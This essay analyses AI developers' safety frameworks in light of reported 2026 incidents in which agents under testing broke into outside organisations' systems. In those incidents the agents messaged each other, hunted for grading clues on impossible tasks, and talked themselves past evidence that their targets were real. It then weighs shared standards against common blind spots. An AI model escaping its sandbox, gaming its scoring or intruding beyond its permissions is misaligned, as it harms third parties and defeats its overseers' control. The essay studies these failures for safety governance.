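Hassabis's standards body would test models before release, when a developer can still hold them back. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of this kind. Nobody had directed the models at those organisations. Both companies already had safety frameworks, so it is possible to check whether the frameworks covered these intrusions.

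### The intrusions

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case, which involved the company's agents, meaning copies of a model that use tools to work on tasks. In May, agents in training began to exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. Agents taking cybersecurity tests did the same in July, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained limited private data. By 19 July they had also gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

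Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July events for METR. They found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. The attackers seem mainly to have been trying to raise their scores. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly, and they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the test was marked.

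OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model entered a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April, and affected three organisations. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious program that ran on 15 outside computers. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

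The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests.

Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, let METR assess the risk from agents working inside the companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running without people's knowledge. The finding concerned what could happen and did not identify an intrusion at Google or Meta. OpenAI has since claimed, in its reply to California's lawsuit, that every major developer had found the same problem. As a defendant,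 OpenAI has an obvious reason to make that claim, and the detailed accounts above all concern its own and Anthropic's models.

### What each framework covered in July

The table compares the frameworks, as they stood in July 2026, with one path to harm, in which a model reaches external systems on its own while its developer is testing it. It includes Google DeepMind and Meta to show whether their frameworks would have done better.

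| Framework | Named the path? | Set a threshold? | Required testing? | Applied before public release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes, under cyber abilities | For cyber abilities, but not for autonomy or undermining safeguards | For cyber abilities | For some internal agents and uses |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Broadly, as loss of control | Yes, but mostly "exploratory" | Yes, before deployment | "In some cases" |
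| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Only in part, as misaligned systems with sensitive access | Yes, but it depends on that access | Through regular risk reports | Yes, in reports on internal models |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Broadly, as undermining human control | Yes, at the lower "tracked" level | Through periodic reviews | Before high-risk internal use |
| Meta, 2026 | Broadly, as loss of control | Yes | Implied by the thresholds | Main condition concerns release |

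OpenAI's framework of April 2025 came closest to describing the danger, and the scenario in it was much like what happened fifteen months later. OpenAI warned that a model with strong cyber skills that could also work alone for long periods might get past monitoring or a sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model's actions. Such a model "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

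The framework's rule on safeguards against misalignment was less clear. It covered "large-scale internal deployment" but did not specify whether tens of thousands of agents taking a test counted. The model mainly responsible was a research model that the company never meant to release, so the usual pre-launch review would not have caught it either.

By then, OpenAI also had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. It covers the four risks in the EU Code, including loss of control. One of its tiers describes a model that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". OpenAI therefore seems to have added loss of control to its published risk categories because of the law, before setting a threshold for it in its own framework. But OpenAI called these tiers exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement,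 and the document covers internal models only in some cases.

Anthropic ran the tests on infrastructure separate from its internal systems and customer data, so the models lacked the access to sensitive assets that its misalignment threshold requires. This separation protected Anthropic, but the models attacked other organisations. Anthropic itself concluded that advanced agents can pose a substantial threat even in environments with nothing sensitive in them.

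Google DeepMind's framework has a similar weakness. To manage the risk from the cyber abilities of models used inside the company, it relies on background checks and access restrictions, which would do little to stop a model that attacks someone without an employee's help. The framework's misalignment level might apply instead, but a routine cyber test does not clearly count as the high-risk internal use that level covers.

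### The case for a shared omission

Few frameworks covered misalignment or loss of control in December 2025, but by July 2026 all four developers in the table had named some version of a model acting on its own as a risk. By then they shared a narrower omission, in that they treated tests as a way to measure danger and paid little attention to the harm a test could cause.

Part of the explanation is that frameworks usually apply safeguards after the test. Harrow's testers, for example, removed Harrow-4's refusals. This is sensible if the danger comes from a customer or a thief, but if it comes from the model, the test may be the riskiest moment, because the model has its full abilities and fewer protections than it will have later.

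The intrusions fit this description. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran the tests without some of the safeguards on their released products. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic believes its ordinary safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

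Both companies had also overlooked evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security and monitoring its internal coding agents. "What this work missed was evaluations", Anthropic wrote in August, especially outside evaluations.

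Impossible tasks were another common factor. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22 per cent) of the 898 tasks in the test, but those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, a model looked for other targets after it had trouble reaching the simulated one. None of the thresholds in the table depends on what a model does when it cannot finish a task.

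The frameworks are meant to prevent disasters, and these break-ins were limited. None came near OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example. But a framework should also pick up early signs of disaster, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for loss of control.

### A named risk with poor safeguards

The Hugging Face attack also supports a different explanation, that OpenAI understood the risk but handled it badly. The company had described the danger in its framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the outside critique, praised the framework for including misalignment during internal use but called the proposed safeguards against it inadequate. METR's study then raised the possibility of rogue agents months before the attack.

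OpenAI also had direct warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They made repairs and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. The staff who had the information needed a rule for passing it on and the power to stop the tests, which a longer list of threat models would not have given them.

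OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This suggests the company had a workable safeguard but did not apply it to these tests. But the estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour.

### Misconfigured tests

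Anthropic's three incidents began with a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside testing company that hosted the environments. The misunderstanding left the environments connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they had some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

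The models' later behaviour makes that description look incomplete. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model did stop once it concluded that its target was real. By 31 August, Anthropic was attributing the incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

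An experiment gives some support to the revised view. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than any publicly available model that Anthropic tried. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in the three incidents. OpenAI reached a similar view from its own training records. During a run that contributed to the model behind the attack, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent.

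In the British case, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain it. Misalignment is the better explanation, although Anthropic had not finished investigating. Poor execution combined with misalignment best explains the Hugging Face attack. Misconfiguration best explains how Anthropic's three incidents started, and misalignment best explains why Opus 4.7 carried on.

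The shared omission may still have contributed to the intrusions. Companies decide where to put monitors and how carefully to check a test environment based on where they expect harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had both built monitoring for other work, so the lack of full coverage here reflected a judgement about risk as well as careless execution.

### How much a few disclosed cases can show

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate does not apply to agent runs in general, because Anthropic counted only runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and its search may have missed some. The rate also cannot be compared with OpenAI's 700 agents, which influenced one another and had different tasks. Anthropic's newest model behaved best, but the company warned against reading much into this because the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

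The cases are also a selected group, because they come from companies that looked for intrusions and published what they found. A developer with no reported incidents might have safer models, or it might keep worse records. The organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the activity, so victims' reports would not reliably reveal intrusions that developers miss or do not publish.

METR's investigation gives independent evidence of the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but much less evidence of its causes. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited them to dates that excluded the training incidents in May and the later compromise of its own systems, and it could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand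 very long transcripts. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that wanting to keep companies willing to invite investigators had affected some of their judgement calls.

OpenAI is therefore the main source for the claim that safeguards existed but were missing from these tests, and Anthropic is the source for the claim of an honest misunderstanding. METR has called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and check whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

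### What the developers changed

Within six weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, both companies had paused some work and announced similar changes.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Required for all tool-using reinforcement learning and tests of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more | An automated monitor that blocks suspected escapes, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Isolation | Stronger sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access | Stronger isolation for high-risk cyber tests |
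| Impossible tasks | Training that rewards a model for stopping safely or asking for help | Outside testers should confirm that each task is solvable |
| Framework | Revision announced, to cover training as well as deployment | No change announced with the new measures |

OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's additional rules for outside testers reflect where its own incidents happened. For instance, testers should tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of saying that it has no access, because that could be untrue.

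These changes are good evidence that the two companies acted alike, which is harder to find than evidence that their documents are alike. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and drew on details OpenAI had published to design its own simulations. The changes came from the companies learning from the same events and from each other, rather than from a common standard or matching thresholds, so their agreement on remedies should not count as two separate discoveries.

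It is also uncertain how far the incident caused OpenAI's changes. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). In the same month, it had concluded that its Astra model might have Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI had already paused access to another internal model after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

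Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August, raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary. The company changed its assessment of its models but not the threshold they must meet.

California's SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a safeguard written into the framework is harder to drop than an internal practice. But OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets the law, and the revision it announced in August was to its Preparedness Framework. If the new monitoring rules appear only in the Preparedness Framework, California may be unable to enforce them under that provision.

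## Benefits of common standards against the risk of a shared error

By July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all named some form of loss of control as a risk, but none had paid much attention to the harm a safety test could do. A common standard that covered this harm would have helped all four companies, but one that left it out might have made the omission harder to notice, because their lists of risks would have matched.

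### What common standards offer

Common standards make results comparable. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, notes that observers can reasonably disagree about what OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" means. Pistillo, who works at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wants to break each dangerous ability into the smaller skills it requires, and to have a standards body define those skills. For example, a model must be able to tell when it is being tested before it can choose to behave well only during tests. If Harrow and its invented rival Calder tested for that skill in the same way, an outsider could compare their results directly.

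Pistillo concedes that experts might not agree on the skills and that any list would be incomplete. Agreeing on a precise meaning for "meaningfully improved assistance" might be easier than building a new classification. He suggests starting with the parts experts already agree on.

Standards also spread good practice, including from smaller AI developers to larger ones. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the highest score on 16 of its 65 criteria to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. G42 promises annual outside audits, NVIDIA promises regular safety drills, and Naver gives its board or risk committee the final decision on a model. Larger developers could adopt all three practices. But these promises may have been easier to make because companies with less capable models face less pressure to act on them.

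A common minimum would reduce the pressure to undercut rivals. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it justify a release partly by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. The same revision made one of its thresholds vaguer. The company had given doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a substantial acceleration of AI research, but now referred only to "historical rates". xAI promised in its draft framework that outside red teams would test its safeguards, but dropped this promise from the final version. A company can make such changes to its own framework alone. To weaken a common standard, it would have to persuade the other members or openly depart from the standard. A common standard would not offer this protection if all the members wanted weaker rules.

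Smaller developers could use a common standard as a template, although following it would cost them a larger share of their revenue than it would cost large developers. Lawmakers could refer to the standard in a statute and leave the technical details to people who can update them more quickly.

### The same omission everywhere

The main objection to common standards is that every developer might rely on the same incomplete account of what could go wrong. Most frameworks start from a fixed list of dangers, and nine of the twelve that SaferAI assessed scored zero for their plans to find unknown ones. OpenAI used to do better. Its 2023 framework set up a workstream to add new categories of risk, and described its categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive".

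A common list could make such gaps worse by drawing money and attention to the dangers on it. Suppose the standard requires six evaluations and Harrow can afford to do only six thoroughly. An employee who suspects a seventh danger must then persuade managers to pay for work that no auditor will check and no customer will ask about. If managers at every developer refuse, nobody investigates the seventh danger.

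This objection applies mainly to a list that developers treat as complete. They could agree on how to measure biological uplift, for instance, and still look for other dangers separately.

### Five developers and one danger

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that five developers each have a probability of 0.2 of missing a particular danger. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five miss it is

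0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

and the probability that at least one misses it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

If all five developers used the same list, their errors might coincide fully. The probability that at least one developer misses the danger and the probability that all five do would then both be 0.2. On average, one developer misses the danger whether or not the errors coincide, but a shared list with this effect makes it less likely that anyone misses it and much more likely that everyone does.

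The better choice depends on whether one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If a single unprotected model would give a novice the help needed for a biological attack, the shared list is safer, because it reduces the probability of at least one failure from 0.67 to 0.2. But if any developer who noticed the danger could warn the others in time, a catastrophe would require all five to miss it, and the shared list would make that 625 times as likely.

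Many dangers fall between these cases. If harm grows with the square of the number of developers who miss the danger, and each of five developers has a 20% chance of missing it, the expected harm is 1.8 units when their errors are independent and 0.2 × 5² = 5 units when their errors are fully shared.

Pooling knowledge could also make each developer less likely to miss the danger. The table shows the effect of reducing that probability from 0.2 to 0.05.

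| Arrangement | Each developer misses it | At least one misses it | All five miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.00032 |
| Fully shared errors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fully shared errors, after pooling | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Independent errors, after pooling | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.0000003 |

Pooling strengthens the case for a shared list when one developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. When a catastrophe requires every developer to fail, a shared list is still worse than separate lists unless pooling reduces the probability of a miss to 0.00032 or less.

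Developers could get much of both benefits by searching separately and then sharing what they find. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of the five finds the danger is 0.99968. If that developer warns the others and they act, all five are protected. But the others may not believe a warning about a danger they looked for and did not find, especially if acting on it would delay a release.

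The figure of 0.00032 also depends heavily on independence. Suppose that the five developers' errors coincide fully for one danger in ten and are independent for the rest. For a danger picked at random, the probability that all five miss it is then

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.02,

more than 60 times the figure for full independence. So it matters whether people who work separately really do make different mistakes.

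### Separately written programs

Software engineers have tested this with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer accepts the majority's answer. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) dates the method to 1978. If each version fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, a given pair fails together once in a million runs. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals.

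*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, each of which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another and accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program that they had already tested thoroughly.

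Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. The published failure rates imply only about 130 such cases if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently at the 99 per cent confidence level.

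About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had improved after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

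If safety researchers are similar, developers will miss some of the same dangers even without a common standard, and 0.00032 is much too low. A common standard therefore removes less independence than the calculation suggests. Frontier developers are probably already less independent than the students were, because they read one another's frameworks, hire one another's staff and take advice from the same organisations.

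The comparison has limits. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other applications. They could also check answers against a trusted program, whereas nobody has a complete list of AI dangers to check a framework against. The programmers all worked from one specification, while AI developers can choose their own threat models, which might make the developers' errors more varied.

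Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment's conclusion was only that several versions might still be more reliable than one, but by less than if they failed independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. Anyone who claimed that five safety frameworks had only a tiny chance of failing together would face the same difficulty.

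### Shared rankings in hiring

Even without a rare disaster, relying on a shared method can make decisions worse. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring. Two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

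Under two conditions, Kleinberg and Raghavan show that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm with a perverse effect. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but the two would hire better people overall if neither used it. The conditions are:

- when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is still better on average than the second choice on that list;
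- a firm that hires second does better, on average, if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate the value of a second ranking with the example of a hiring committee that has two places to fill. After hiring the first person on its list, the committee can hire the second, or meet again the next day and make a new ranking. Under the first condition, it should meet again. The new ranking is no more accurate than the old one, but it gives the committee another chance to find a good candidate it underrated.

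The result applies to an algorithm that is only somewhat better than human judgement. With an almost perfect algorithm, the firms would almost always hire the two best candidates. A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), found an upper limit on the loss in the hiring markets it studied, and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It left open how serious the loss is in some other models.

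Hiring is a weaker comparison for safety frameworks than software is, because two developers can adopt the same good threat model without either losing anything, while two firms cannot hire the same person. Hiring is a better comparison for research effort. If five developers can each study three dangers and all use the same ranking, they will study the same three and none will study the fourth. A developer using its own, slightly worse ranking might do more good by studying a danger the others have neglected.

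### Banks that fail together

Banking gives a closer parallel to the choice between frequent small failures and rare general ones. Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes a model by Nicholas Beale, David Rand and Martin Nowak in which making individual banks safer may make the whole system more dangerous. A bank usually lowers its own risk by spreading its money across different assets, but if many banks spread their money in similar ways, they may all fail at once. The three researchers call this conflict between each bank's safety and the system's the regulator's dilemma in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*.

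Suppose, for example, that two kinds of loan each have a 5 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of their value and a 10 per cent chance of losing 30 per cent. Otherwise they hold their value. Losses on one kind are independent of losses on the other. A bank fails if it loses at least a quarter of its assets.

If each of two banks holds a different kind of loan, each fails with probability 0.15, and both fail with probability 0.15² = 0.0225. If both banks split their money equally between the two kinds, a bank fails when either kind has the larger loss or both have the smaller one. The probability of this is

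(1 − 0.95²) + 0.1² = 0.1075.

Each bank is now less likely to fail, but if one fails, so does the other. The probability that both fail has therefore risen from 0.0225 to 0.1075, while the probability that at least one fails has fallen from about 0.28 to 0.1075.

*Inefficient diversification* reaches a similar conclusion in a model where selling off a failed bank's assets is costly. However, *Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems* (Kobayashi, 2013) points out that one bank's default damages other banks' balance sheets. Making banks more different therefore reduces one source of general failure but causes more individual defaults, each of which can spread. The same problem could arise with AI if someone stole the weights of one poorly protected model and used them against everyone else.

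These three studies concern banks that hold similar assets, not banks that use similar methods to judge risk. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite an account of the financial crisis in which lenders' credit assessments had become alike and then failed badly when the economy changed. *A simulation of the insurance industry* examines insurers that use similar risk models, and warns that similar investments could make matters much worse if many firms had to sell at once.

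AI developers differ from banks in two ways that weaken the comparison. Banks affect one another through prices and debts, even without any contact between their managers, but a threat model missing from one developer's framework will not automatically be missing from a rival's. Bank regulators can also use long records of losses to estimate how often assets fall in value together. No comparable records exist for severe AI accidents, so a regulator could not calculate how much developers' frameworks ought to differ.

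### Dangers that critics say are missing

Some critics think existing frameworks already share important omissions. Pistillo collects several of their complaints, including calls to cover more types of risk and to focus more on the risks AI poses today. Shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, he observed that OpenAI's framework did not cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its overseers would reject, although OpenAI's own report on its o1 model had already discussed this behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI added related abilities to its framework as subjects for research, which at least partly closed the gap.

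A gradual loss of human influence, the passive form of loss of control described earlier, is harder to fit into a framework. Suppose that over ten years banks, hospitals and ministries give AI systems more and more of their work. Each change saves money, and the employees who could do the work without AI retire. No model attacks anyone or escapes, and each new version of Harrow's model passes every test. By the time people object to the results, they may no longer be able to run these institutions without AI.

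The criteria that OpenAI and Meta use to choose risks could justify leaving out a gradual loss of influence. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's test is similar, but it uses "catastrophic" in place of "severe" and doesn't require the risk to be measurable. A gradual loss of influence is not instantaneous, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Cohere leaves out autonomy and self-replication because the research is immature, and that reason would apply here too.

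I find this reply partly convincing. A threshold for one model is a poor way to manage a change that involves many models and customers over many years. Governments are better placed to decide which public jobs people must keep doing, and to check whether people still can. But slow harm can also be irremediable, so the criteria do not clearly exclude it. The reply also depends on somebody else watching for the danger. If every developer leaves it to governments, and governments assume that the developers' frameworks cover all the serious risks, nobody will be responsible for it.

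### A common minimum with separate searches

One remedy is to agree on a minimum and leave developers free to do more. The minimum should be strictest where a single failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack. For dangers that nobody has identified yet, it is more valuable for developers to search in different ways. The EU Code combines the two approaches by requiring signatories to assess four fixed risks and look for others.

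Developers can easily come to treat a minimum standard as a target, because work beyond it costs money and may bring no reward. They could counter this by publishing the additional risks they considered and why they accepted or rejected each one. Other companies could then see a danger they had missed, or find a mistake in the reasons for dismissing one. Some details would have to stay private. Ee and colleagues recommend considering limits on access to databases of attack methods, which malicious people could use.

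A duty to search for new risks is hard to enforce, since a careful search and a careless one can both find nothing. Regulators can more easily check the process than the result. They can ask who took part, what methods they used and which possibilities they rejected. Several existing promises would fail even a light check. Amazon and G42 suggest only that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for emerging ones. Meta does more, with workshops and a process for adding new kinds of risk, but SaferAI notes that this process begins only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish. A less capable model could still do harm in a way Meta had not foreseen.

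Knight and Leveson's results suggest that asking five similar teams to search would be inefficient, because they would probably overlook some of the same things. Hardware engineers look for causes that could make several parts fail at once and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs different. Developers could also make their searches differ deliberately. Harrow might work backwards from possible disasters, Calder might study what its models do when they cannot finish a task, and a third company might start from accidents in other industries. They could then compare their findings.

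### Threat models written by outsiders

Outsiders could write some of the threat models. They have less reason to overlook a danger that would delay a product, and they may know things that developers don't. For example, a hospital manager might notice how staff come to depend on a system, and an insurer might notice that many of its customers use the same one. Outsiders now have little formal influence on how developers test their models. None of the twelve frameworks scored above 25 per cent for outside involvement in reviewing or shaping the methods.

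One group of outsiders would not be enough, however expert. METR helped to develop the idea of safety frameworks, advised Anthropic, compared the published documents and wrote an example for others to copy. If METR overlooked a danger, its advice could spread the omission as effectively as an industry standard would. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier software experiment in which one person wrote all the specifications, using three different specification languages, so they all depended on the same person's understanding of the problem.

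It would be better for several groups with different training to write their threat models before reading the developers' lists. They would still need enough access to unreleased models to know what those models can do. Developers would also have to explain why they rejected an outside threat model. Otherwise, they could collect advice and ignore it.

### Methods from older industries

Engineers in other industries have procedures for finding dangers that nobody has listed. Ziosi and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000 (general), ISO/IEC 23894 (which applies ISO 31000 to AI) and ISO 14971 (medical devices). The standards describe how to identify risks, while the frameworks mostly start with a preset list. Organisations that follow the standards are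 also expected to consider the limits of their knowledge, which the frameworks tend not to mention.

Ziosi and colleagues mention the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), among other procedures. Its users take each part of a process and ask what would happen if it departed from the plan, using prompts such as "no", "more" and "other than". For one of Harrow's safety tests, combining "more" with "network access" would raise the possibility that a supposedly isolated model could reach the internet, and combining "no" with "solution" would suggest that the task might be impossible. Both conditions contributed to the intrusions of 2026. But the right prompts are easy to choose afterwards, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that researchers have hardly explored whether such methods work for frontier AI.

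The standards also connect tests to risk more clearly, because organisations following them turn the results of an analysis into estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI developers cannot yet produce a figure like that, but they could explain what a test result implies about the likelihood of harm and how uncertain they are.

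Ziosi and colleagues credit frameworks with concrete thresholds, early indicators that trigger deeper tests, and attempts to measure what a model can do with additional tools. General standards, by contrast, are often too abstract to specify which test a developer should run. They also change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and Pistillo says a new one usually takes about three years to develop.

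Ee and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including general measures, such as good governance and protection against insiders, that help against both known and unknown threats. They also describe an accident in which several layers failed together. In 1961, a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, and only the last prevented a detonation. The bomb was less safe than the number of mechanisms suggested, because one accident could disable three of them.

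Pistillo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could write an early version of a common standard while the formal bodies do their slower work. That would save time, but the formal bodies might repeat the Forum's omissions. Repeated omissions are more likely if the early version lists dangers than if it sets out a procedure for finding them, since two developers can follow the same procedure and find different dangers.
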